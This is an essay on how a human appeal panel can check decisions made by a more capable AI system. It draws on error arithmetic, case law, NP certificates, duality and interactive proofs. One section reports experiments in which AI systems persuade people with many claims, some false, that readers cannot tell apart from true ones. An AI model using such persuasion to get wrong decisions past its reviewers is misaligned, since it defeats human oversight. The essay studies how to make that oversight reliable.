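# Checking decisions one could not have made: can human review of superhuman decisions stay meaningful?

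## What would make an appeal against a superhuman decision meaningful?

In an appeal, someone other than the original decision-maker reviews a decision and sets it aside if it is wrong. People appeal against tax assessments, refused visas and stopped benefits, and most legal systems treat the chance to appeal as part of fair government. The usual assumption is that the reviewer can judge the matter at least as well as the original decision-maker. Public bodies already let software make some decisions, and an AI system may eventually make them more accurately than any official and defend them better than any lawyer. It would then be unclear what an appeal to a human could add.

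One proposal is to require the system to give a justification for each decision that people can check, even though they could not have produced it. The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where a weak verifier can sometimes check the work of a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

### The panel's dilemma

Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's disability payments. An AI system (the decider) made the decision after reading her medical notes, her work history and millions of comparable files. In cases where the truth later became known, it has been more accurate than any human panel. She appeals to a panel of three people (the reviewer).

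The panel can hear the whole case again and replace the original decision with its own, as social security tribunals in Britain do today. In an invented example, the decider gets 95 of every 100 cases right, and the panel, working independently, gets 90 right. Of 1,000 appealed decisions, 50 are wrong. The panel corrects 45 of them, but it also overturns 95 decisions that were correct. Errors rise from 50 to 100, and about two thirds of the reversals are mistakes.

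If each case has two possible outcomes, the share of wrong decisions after the appeals is *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*b*, where *e* is the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *a* is the chance that the panel overturns a wrong decision, and *b* is the chance that it overturns a right one. That is lower than *e* only if *a*/*b* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When *e* is 5%, the panel has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and the panel above is 9 times as likely. If the decider errs once in 100 cases, the panel has to be more than 99 times as likely.

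Appeals work better if claimants have some sense of when a decision against them is wrong. If 20% of the appealed decisions were wrong, the bar would fall to 4, and the same panel would halve the errors. A panel could also send doubtful cases back for a fresh decision, which takes time but need not reduce accuracy. Still, the bar rises as the decider improves, so a panel of fixed ability will eventually do more harm than good by deciding cases again.

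The panel could leave the decision in place and judge only which side makes the better case. But if the decider argues equally well for its right and wrong decisions, *a* and *b* are equal. The panel then defers almost every time, and its few reversals are unrelated to whether the decision was wrong.

### What persuasion experiments show

There is now decent evidence that AI systems argue more persuasively than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person. The AI partners were frontier models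 such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human partners included laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion 13.9 points more than a control conversation on a non-political subject. Debaters moved opinion 6.0 points less than the AI, and canvassers in the third experiment moved it 5.9 points less. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and reply time.

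| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect relative to unconstrained AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

Most of the advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75).

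The most important result for appeals is that participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A tribunal could remove much of the AI's advantage by capping the length of submissions, but that alone would not make its verdicts accurate.

None of this shows that a tribunal would defer. The participants were paid survey-takers discussing policy, with no case file and no duty to get anything right. The effects also faded. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, although an appeal panel rules while the effect is still strong.

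*This House Debates AI*, an older experiment, suggests that the gap is smaller when outside judges are the audience. Independent raters scored 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, and the model won 51.2% of them. An appeal panel is more like those raters than like a person being persuaded in a chat, but the model was much weaker than those Hackenburg and colleagues used, so the two results are hard to compare. Still, persuasiveness seems to be a poor guide to correctness when one side can produce as many persuasive arguments as it needs.

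### Checking instead of deciding

Both of the panel's options assume that it must form a view on the whole question, either by its own work or by listening. The proposal drops that assumption. Suppose the decider stopped the payments because the claimant had earned more than the permitted amount in March, in a job that her employer had recorded under her maiden name. An official might have searched for weeks without finding the entry. Once the decider points to it, the panel can ask the employer for the payroll record, confirm that it belongs to the claimant, and compare one number with the limit in the regulations. The panel can do this even though it could not have found the entry itself, and it needs no opinion about how good the system is. Computer scientists have worked out when checking an answer is easier than finding it, but many questions cannot be checked this easily.

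The proposal depends on distinguishing explanations, justifications and certificates. An *explanation* describes how a decision arose, for example that the model gave most weight to these documents and the score fell below the threshold. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision is acceptable, for example that the regulations bar anyone who earns above the limit and the claimant did. A *certificate* is evidence, supplied with an answer, that lets anyone check the answer quickly without trusting its author. In this case, it is the payroll entry and a way to confirm it at the source. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong, and a fluent, relevant justification can be false. A certificate can settle the matter, but the claimant may still feel that nobody gave her a reason. Whether the state also owes her one is a separate question.

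Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, distinguishes explanation from justification in much the same way, following earlier legal writing that separates how a public body decided from why. Huang and Grote (2026), however, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for defending the use of a model at all, across everyone it affects. They contrast it with *recourse*, which helps a person get a better result next time, and with *contestability*, which they define as giving a person enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked.

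Most technical work on opaque systems has produced explanations, often in the hope that people could use them to contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the hope is largely misplaced. Their argument starts from three versions of one decision. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay:

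- The *normatively correct* decision follows the fact itself. The bank approves the loan if this applicant would repay it.
- The *epistemically correct* decision follows the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features. The bank approves if that probability exceeds a threshold it has chosen, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong.
- The *actual* decision follows the model's estimate of that probability, computed from whatever data the bank holds, errors included.

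A successful challenge has to show that the actual decision differs from one of the other two. Standard explanations do not show this. An applicant may learn that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised her chances, which looks absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to hers. The bank can concede that this is odd and still maintain that it judged *her* correctly. A counterfactual explanation ("you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income") has the same weakness, because it describes what the model would decide at an income she does not have.

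Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade the bank by its own standards. The first is a false entry in her data that changes the result once corrected. The second is a fact the model ignored that overrides the rest. The third is *predictive multiplicity*, where other models with equal empirical and theoretical support make conflicting predictions about her.

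The benefits claimant's most promising ground of appeal is the false entry. If the March earnings belong to another woman with the same name, the claimant can show this with a bank statement, and the panel can check it however clever the decider is. An appeal based on multiplicity is harder to make against a superhuman system, because someone would have to supply rival models of equal quality.

Someone has to find this evidence against a decision, and Huang and Grote place that burden on the person affected, who has to detect the error herself. Under the proposal, the decider must instead show that the decision is right in a form the panel can test, and a decision without a valid certificate fails even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. This greatly helps the claimant, but some correct decisions will also fail because the decider cannot produce a certificate for them.

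### Four tests

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Submitters disagreed about what contestability is, but tended to hold that contesting an algorithm's decision requires the same processes as contesting a person's. That is sensible while reviewers can match the system, but when the system outperforms them, a review can follow all the same steps without correcting any errors.

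A review is *meaningful*, in the sense used from here on, if it can overturn a decision and does so more often when the decision is wrong than when it is right. Two further conditions concern how a weaker reviewer could manage that, which makes four tests:

- Power: the reviewer can overturn the decision, and the reversal takes effect.
- Accuracy: wrong decisions fail the review more often than right ones.
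- Effort: the check fits the time and skill that the reviewer actually has.
- Independence: the check does not rest on the decider's word.

A panel that decided appeals by tossing a coin would meet the requirement for power but not the one for accuracy. A panel with a week to audit ten thousand pages of model output would fail the requirement for effort, whatever its legal authority.

The accuracy test is easy to pass. The panel that redecided every case passed it, overturning 90% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, but still doubled the number of errors. When the decider is very good, a review must also leave nearly all correct decisions in place, which is why certificates are attractive. If correct decisions reliably come with valid certificates and wrong ones rarely do, *b* falls towards zero and *a* rises towards one.

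Independence is the easiest of the four to fail without noticing. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each with a single defect, and ran an automatic format check on them. The check caught every variant with a missing required field and none of the others, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. More careful checks would catch more defects, but a false record that is complete and consistent would pass them all, because nothing inside a record can show that it matches the world. Brandes also looked at 25 real statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding with one author checking it, so the proportion is unreliable. The statements do show how a duty to give reasons can produce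 paperwork that nobody could use to test a decision.

### How far the law already goes

Courts have long reviewed decisions without remaking them. When an American court reviews a federal agency's decision, it judges the reasons the agency gave when it acted. As Brandes recounts, the Supreme Court restated in 2020 that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. If the explanation is too thin to review, the court usually obtains a fuller one from the agency. EU courts likewise treat a missing statement of reasons as a defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. These rules show that checking a decision can be a legitimate form of appeal. They do not guarantee that the check is independent, since the court mostly accepts the record it is given.

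*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) came closer to that point. The district had used scores from a private company's statistical model to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to dismiss them. The company treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recompute a score. A federal court in Texas held that the teachers' constitutional due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district could reverse a dismissal, but it had no way to tell a miscalculated score from a sound one. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The ruling therefore remains a trial-court opinion, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

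The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with something close to the effort test in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that EU data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data, in a form she can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must submit the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment binds courts throughout the EU. The explanation it guarantees is less than a certificate, because the claimant learns how the company says it used her data but may still be unable to check whether that account is true.

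Section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under its general rules, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When such a decision uses personal data and has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation responsible must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Parliament did not define "meaningful", beyond requiring attention to how far the decision relies on profiling, but it gave ministers power to specify by regulation what does and does not qualify. The threshold is lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them.

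Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fills part of the gap. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a person has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter" the decision before it takes effect. Its draft guidance on what happens after that, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, describes human intervention as a review of the decision "with the possibility that you could change it".

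Both passages are mainly about power, but competence is harder to interpret here. Nobody is competent, in the ordinary sense, to improve on a superhuman decision, though a person may well be competent to check a certificate for one. Human involvement in the original decision also affects the right to appeal. If an official's part in that decision counts as meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the claimant loses these particular rights to human review. An organisation that overrates its officials' involvement can therefore deny people an appeal without intending to. This is a real risk. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

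The British rules are not yet final. Consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code that courts must take into account is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. EU regulators are already enforcing the right to human review. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

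These rules give the least support to the accuracy test. A regulator can check whether the reviewer had authority, training and time, but this would not show whether the decisions the reviewer reverses were wrong. The closest thing to an accuracy test in American law is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits in which the Supreme Court told courts to weigh the risk of a mistaken deprivation and the probable value of extra safeguards in reducing it. Estimating that value for a human panel reviewing a superhuman decider would require cases where the right answer is known independently of the panel and the decider, and a count of how often the panel overturned correct and incorrect decisions.

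## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Certificates can help a panel only if some answers are much easier to check than to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example. Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are more than 10²⁶³ such groups among just 1,000 users. But a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs.

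### Problems with short certificates

The list of names is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker quickly confirm that the answer is yes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which such a certificate exists whenever the answer is yes, and nothing passes the check when the answer is no.

The formal definition treats a question as a set *L*, which contains every input for which the answer is yes. In the Facebook example, the input *x* is the whole friendship network together with the number 300. *L* is in NP if there is a checking procedure *V* that runs in polynomial time (the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of *x*) and a polynomial *p* such that:

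- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, there is a certificate *w*, no longer than *p*(|*x*|), for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts. Here |*x*| is the length of *x*.
- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, *V*(*x*, *w*) rejects for every *w*.

Soundness is the property an appeal needs most, because it holds for every possible *w*, however clever or persuasive the author of *w* is.

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer doesn't need a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains more than P, but nobody has proved it, and computer scientists disagree about how near a proof is. Just after OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of an algebraic version of the conjecture, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*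 (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof that NP contains more than P was "not far". Eight days later, in December 2026, his fellow complexity theorist Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime. Fortnow argues in the blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the algebraic result does not supply a technique for ordinary computation.

Beliefs about how hard answers are to find can also change. In October both companies claimed that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the claimed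 algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP would remain open even if the result stands.

An appeal panel can mostly ignore these disputes, because a certificate it can check is useful whether the decider took a second or a year to find it. It matters more that NP is defined by how work grows with the size of a problem, not by how much effort a person needs. A check that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length *n* counts as quick, and a certificate of polynomial length can still fill a million pages. Looking up 44,850 friendships is trivial for a computer, but a clerk who spent ten seconds on each would need about 125 hours. To pass the effort test, a certificate has to be short enough for the people who will check it, or they need checking software they have good reason to trust.

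The work a short certificate can save is also limited. If a valid certificate is *k* bits long, a panel without it could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so having it cannot cut the work by more than a factor of 2ᵏ. For example, pointing to one payroll entry among a million takes about 20 bits and can spare the panel at most about a million checks. *A Verifier Hierarchy* (2025) studies this trade-off between certificate length and work saved. Sometimes the saving is much smaller than it looks. Knowing how far to rotate one string of letters helps in checking that it is a rotation of another, but a good search method can settle the question in roughly one pass without the hint.

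### A clinic's plan and the proof that it is best

Finding 300 mutual friends is a yes-or-no question, whereas governments often have to choose the best of many options. Suppose a clinic runs two kinds of session. A routine session treats three patients and a complex session treats two. If the clinic runs *x* routine sessions and *y* complex ones in a day, it treats 3*x* + 2*y* patients. It faces three limits:

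- There are rooms for four sessions, so *x* + *y* ≤ 4.
- A routine session occupies one nurse for the day and a complex session occupies three. Six nurses are on duty, so *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6.
- The equipment allows at most three routine sessions, so *x* ≤ 3.

The decider proposes three routine sessions and one complex session. The clinic has postponed one patient's complex treatment, and that patient appeals, arguing that a better plan would have treated more people. The panel can easily confirm that the plan respects the limits (3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 = 3) and treats 9 + 2 = 11 patients, but it still has to find out whether another plan would treat 12.

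The decider can settle this by giving the panel three numbers, 2, 0 and 1, one for each limit. The panel multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results.

| Limit | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* ≤ 4 | 2 | 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8 |
| *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6 | 0 | nothing |
| *x* ≤ 3 | 1 | *x* ≤ 3 |
| Sum | | 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11 |

The left side of the last row is the number of patients. Any plan within the limits therefore treats at most 11, and the proposed plan treats 11, so no plan does better. The multipliers are a certificate of optimality, which a layperson can check with school arithmetic without knowing how the decider found the plan or the multipliers.

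With numbers this small, the panel could also try all nine possible plans. But if a hospital had fifty kinds of session and could run each zero to ten times, there would be more than 10⁵² combinations, far too many to try. The certificate would still need only one multiplier per limit, although the panel would want a computer to do the adding.

A dishonest or mistaken decider cannot pass this check. Suppose it proposed two routine sessions and one complex session, which treat 8 patients, and claimed this was the best possible plan. It would need multipliers that prove no permitted plan treats more than 8, and none exist because one permitted plan treats 11. But the certificate takes the limits and the goal as given. If a seventh nurse was available, or if the clinic should have counted urgent cases first, checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

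The clinic is a small case of *linear programming*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. In general form, the task is to choose quantities *x* ≥ 0 that maximise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b*, where *c* lists the value of each activity, *A* lists what each activity uses, and *b* lists what is available. Now take any multipliers *u* ≥ 0 for which the combined limits give every activity at least its value, so that *A*ᵀ*u* ≥ *c*. Then for every permitted plan,

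*c*·*x* ≤ (*A*ᵀ*u*)·*x* = *u*·(*Ax*) ≤ *u*·*b*.

Every such *u* therefore proves an upper bound of *u*·*b*. By the *duality theorem*, whenever a best plan exists, some *u* gives a bound equal to its value. A decider that has found the best plan can therefore always prove that it is best. Cook remarks in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a powerful computer might find such a solution and a phone could verify it.

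### Certifying algorithms

Many other problems have certificates that are as easy to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that produce, with each answer, a certificate that the answer is correct. It counts more than 100 of these *certifying algorithms*, including methods for finding shortest paths and for pairing up as many people as possible. Users can check an answer without knowing how the program works, and even if the program is faulty, because the check concerns only the answer.

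One of their examples can easily be recast as a public decision. A council has to place homeless people in two hostels, and court orders require some pairs to stay apart. If a safe division exists, the program returns it, and a panel can confirm that no order covers two people in the same hostel. If no safe division exists, the program returns a ring of people in which each has an order against the next. For instance, Ann has an order against Bob, Bob against Cal, Cal against Dee, Dee against Eve, and Eve against Ann. If Ann goes into the first hostel, Bob must go into the second, Cal into the first, Dee into the second and Eve into the first, but Eve and Ann must stay apart. Any ring with an odd number of people leads to the same contradiction.

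The panel only has to confirm that the five orders exist and follow the argument round the ring. Only the programmer has to know that such a ring always exists when a division is impossible. McConnell and colleagues stress that the user should understand *why* the certificate proves the answer, in addition to having a simple way to check it. The hostel ring and the clinic's multipliers meet that standard, but the recent mathematical proofs mostly do not. Aaronson assumes that proofs released by OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he learns otherwise, partly because software has checked so many of them, but he expects people may need years to understand them. A panel in that position would be relying on the checking software, which is still much safer than relying on the decider.

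The idea is ancient, but a practical failure convinced Mehlhorn and his co-author Näher that algorithm libraries should be designed around it. LEDA, a widely used software library, included a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the test contained an error that nobody discovered until after years of intensive use. The test answered only yes or no, so users had nothing to check. A certifying version would have exposed the error the first time it produced a wrong answer, because the certificate would have failed the check. A failed check can also mean that the answer is right and only the certificate is wrong, but McConnell and colleagues advise users to reject the answer in either case. That rule is sensible for software but would be harsh for a decision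 on which someone's income depends.

Every deterministic program can provably be made certifying, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. The result assumes that someone already has a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has one for a neural network that judges disability claims, and it is hard to say what such a proof would have to show. So for most government decisions, someone has to find a natural certificate for that particular kind of question.

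### Why "no" is harder to prove than "yes"

The clinic's certificate is unusual because it proves a negative, that no plan treats more than 11 patients. The duality theorem guarantees such a proof only if plans may include fractions of a session. The clinic had one because its best plan happened to use whole numbers even when fractions were allowed.

Suppose instead that ten patients are waiting and any two of them need the same machine, so the clinic can treat at most one of each pair. This gives 45 limits of the form *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1. Adding them shows that nine times the total is at most 45, so the clinic can treat at most five patients. No choice of multipliers proves a maximum below five, yet the clinic can treat only one patient. A person can see this at once, because treating any two would break one of the limits. For whole-number problems in general, though, nobody knows of a kind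 of certificate that is always short and always proves that a plan is best.

The definition of NP has the same imbalance, because it guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. Co-NP is the class of questions that have short certificates when the answer is no. Some questions belong to both classes, including the hostel problem and any linear program. If the patient claims that the clinic could have treated 12 people, the multipliers disprove this by turning her claim into 12 ≤ 11. But nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that Facebook contains *no* group of 300 mutual friends. Cook describes the difficulty as knowing whether one has looked hard enough. Most researchers believe that NP and co-NP are different, which would mean that some correct "no" answers have no short proof. Nobody has proved this either, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

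In an appeal, it is therefore often much easier to show that a better option existed than to show that none did. Suppose a health authority sends a mobile clinic round 20 villages, and people in the last village complain that the route is too long. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. If a villager finds a shorter one, the appeal panel can confirm this by adding up 20 distances. To show that no shorter route exists, the authority has to rule out every alternative. Specialised software can often do this, particularly for so few villages, but the record of its work may be too long for anyone to read.

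A claim that no suitable option exists can be checked when there are few enough options to list. If an authority says that no care home within 20 miles had a suitable room, and there are 60 homes in that area, it can list all 60 and say why each was unsuitable. Somebody can check that list in a day or two. Checking becomes difficult when the options are combinations, such as routes, timetables or rosters, because their number grows so quickly with the size of the problem.

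The form of the reason also matters in individual cases. "She earned more than the limit in March" is a claim that something exists, and one payroll entry can prove it. "Nothing in her medical history shows that she cannot work" is a claim about the whole history, so no single page can prove it, though one letter from a specialist could refute it. A refusal based on the second kind of reason is therefore hard to confirm but easy to overturn if somebody finds such a letter. The claimant's failure to find one is weak evidence that the refusal was right, especially if she had to search thousands of pages without help. Similarly, anyone can confirm a software security flaw by exploiting it, but it is much harder to show that a program has none.

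### When producing an answer is easier than checking it

These examples are poor evidence that checking is usually easier than finding, because NP consists by definition of problems with answers that are easy to check. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this point with a case where finding an answer is easier than checking it.

A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is easy, since it can print a single word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. The program would run forever if the result was "halts" and stop if the result was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong about this program either way.

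Someone writing a program can pick an easy case, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) relates this to the number of correct answers. If a question has exactly one, finding it is at least as hard as checking a proposed answer, because anyone who can find the correct answer can compare the proposed one with it. As the number of correct answers grows, finding gets easier because any of them will do, but the checker still has to judge borderline cases, so which task is harder depends on the question.

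Experiments on language models do not show a universal advantage for checking either. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then marked their own solutions step by step, and human annotators supplied the correct marks. With few exceptions, the share of steps a model marked correctly was larger than the share it had solved correctly. These shares would have been equal for a model that approved every step, so this is some evidence that the models recognised their own errors. It is not strong evidence for the hardest problems, where a model that rejected every step would also have marked well.

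Results on factual questions are less consistent. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one experiment that found no gap between checking and answering on a standard set of factual questions. Its own tests with invented facts found a robust advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It also cites work on a different kind of task where models seemed to be better at generating answers than at verifying them. A model checking its own work is also not much like a person checking a stronger system.

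### What it costs to demand a proof

One reply to the halting example is that a reviewer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The programmer can usually comply, for instance by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. Similarly, the law could require a decider to submit only decisions that it can prove. The panel would then never have to judge an arbitrary decision, so the impossibility result would not apply.

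A theorem in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) makes this requirement look very easy to meet. If an efficient program uses random bits to generate only members of some set, the bits that produced each item can serve as its certificate. The checker reruns the program on those bits and sees whether the same item comes out.

But the proof assumes that the program never generates a wrong item, which is what is in dispute in an appeal. If a panel reran an AI system on the same file with the same random bits, it could confirm that the system had made the decision. This could expose an official who had tampered with the result. But the rerun would also repeat any error the system had made, so it fails the requirement of independence as a test of the decision itself.

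Requiring every answer to come with a certificate that proves it correct will exclude some good answers. This is unavoidable even for computer programs, because any fixed and reliable method of proof will fail to prove that some programs halt on every input, even though they do. For public decisions, how much this matters depends on how often the decider can certify a correct decision and on what happens when it cannot.

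Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong, and that the decider can certify 70% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Then 665 decisions stand. The other 335 fail the check, although 285 of them are correct.

| Rule | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 appeals |
|---|---|
| Every decision stands | 50 |
| The panel redecides all 1,000 and is right 90% of the time | 100 |
| The panel redecides the 335 and is right 90% of the time | about 34 |
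| The panel redecides the 335 and is right 80% of the time | 67 |
| The claimant wins all 335 | 285 |

The requirement reduces errors in the third row, which assumes that the panel is as accurate on the leftover cases as on the rest. That may be optimistic, because cases without a certificate are probably harder than average. If the panel's accuracy on them falls to 80%, the requirement produces more errors than letting every decision stand. The last row has the most errors, though a legislature might still prefer it if it thinks wrongly stopping a payment is much worse than wrongly continuing one.

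More generally, let *e* again be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of correct decisions that the decider can certify, and *r* the panel's error rate on all other appealed decisions. If wrong decisions never pass the check, the share of wrong outcomes is *r*(1 − (1 − *e*)*c*). This is lower than *e* only if *c* is greater than (1 − *e*/*r*)/(1 − *e*). If the panel errs in 10% of the leftover cases, a decider that errs in 5% of appealed cases has to certify at least 53% of its correct decisions, and one that errs in 1% has to certify at least 91%. As with the panel that decided every case again, the standard rises as the decider improves.

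Checking is easier when the decider is free to change what it claims. If it cannot prove that the mobile clinic's route is the shortest, it may still be able to prove that no route is more than 3% shorter, and the villagers might reasonably accept that. It could also choose a slightly worse route for which a proof is available. Planning problems often have many acceptable answers, so the decider can avoid the ones that are hard to defend, although people disagree about how far real-world plans can be checked.

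A claim for benefits offers much less freedom. The claimant either meets the conditions or does not, and the office cannot replace her case with a similar one that is easier to prove. If the office sends the decision back and the decider still finds no certificate, somebody has to decide without one whether she gets paid.

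## How much can a reviewer establish by questioning one untrusted system?

A certificate is a fixed document, and many correct decisions seem to have no short one. But a panel can also question the decider. If the decider cannot predict the questions, its answers can prove claims for which nobody knows a short certificate.

Suppose customs officers hold a shipment of olive oil because the decider reports that the oil differs from the importer's registered sample. The importer insists they are identical, and nobody on the panel can see, smell or taste a difference. The decider has a chemical sensor, but the panel has no reason to trust the readings. So a clerk tosses a coin out of the decider's sight to choose between the shipment and the sample, fills a plain cup from the one chosen, and asks the decider which oil it is. The clerk does this 20 times. If the oils are identical, the decider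 can only guess, and its chance of being right every time is about one in a million.

If the decider gets all 20 right, the panel can be confident that the two bottles differ, though it still does not know how. The difference could be their temperature, so the clerk has to keep that the same. Computer scientists use the same test to prove that one network is not a relabelled copy of another.

### Chance and exchange

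Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. The verifier has limited time and can toss coins. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and the verifier does not trust it. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. With *L* again standing for all the inputs for which the answer is yes, the exchange has to meet two conditions:

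- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, a prover that follows the rules makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than 1/3, whatever it does.

The exact thresholds matter little, because the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh coin tosses until the chance of error is tiny.

The extra power depends on the verifier's coin tosses. Without them, the prover could work out every question in advance and write down all the answers, and that document would be an ordinary NP certificate. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any interactive proof can be converted into one where the verifier tosses its coins openly. A tribunal using such a proof could draw its questions in public, as long as nobody knew them beforehand.

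The transcript of such a hearing is weaker evidence than a certificate, because anyone who knew the coin tosses in advance could have staged 20 correct answers about the oil. A higher court reading the transcript would have to trust that the tosses were random.

IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP and co-NP, so the claim that Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends has an interactive proof, although nobody knows a short certificate for it. PSPACE also contains questions about strategy, such as whether a flood authority can keep a town dry for 30 days whatever rain falls, when each day's best choice depends on what has already happened. Most researchers believe that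 PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a weak verifier can check far more by asking random questions than by reading written certificates.

In Shamir's theorem the prover may need an astronomical amount of time. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later designed *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. For computations that split well into parallel steps, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. A council could use one to prove to a parent with a laptop that it had followed its published procedure for allocating school places.

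### Checking a sum without adding it up

Shamir's proof builds on the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan presented in 1990. The prover states the total of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones, and the verifier checks this total without adding up the terms. If each variable stands for a yes-or-no choice and the formula equals 1 when a combination meets all the requirements and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of acceptable combinations. A total of zero then proves that none exists, the kind of "no" that is hard to certify in writing.

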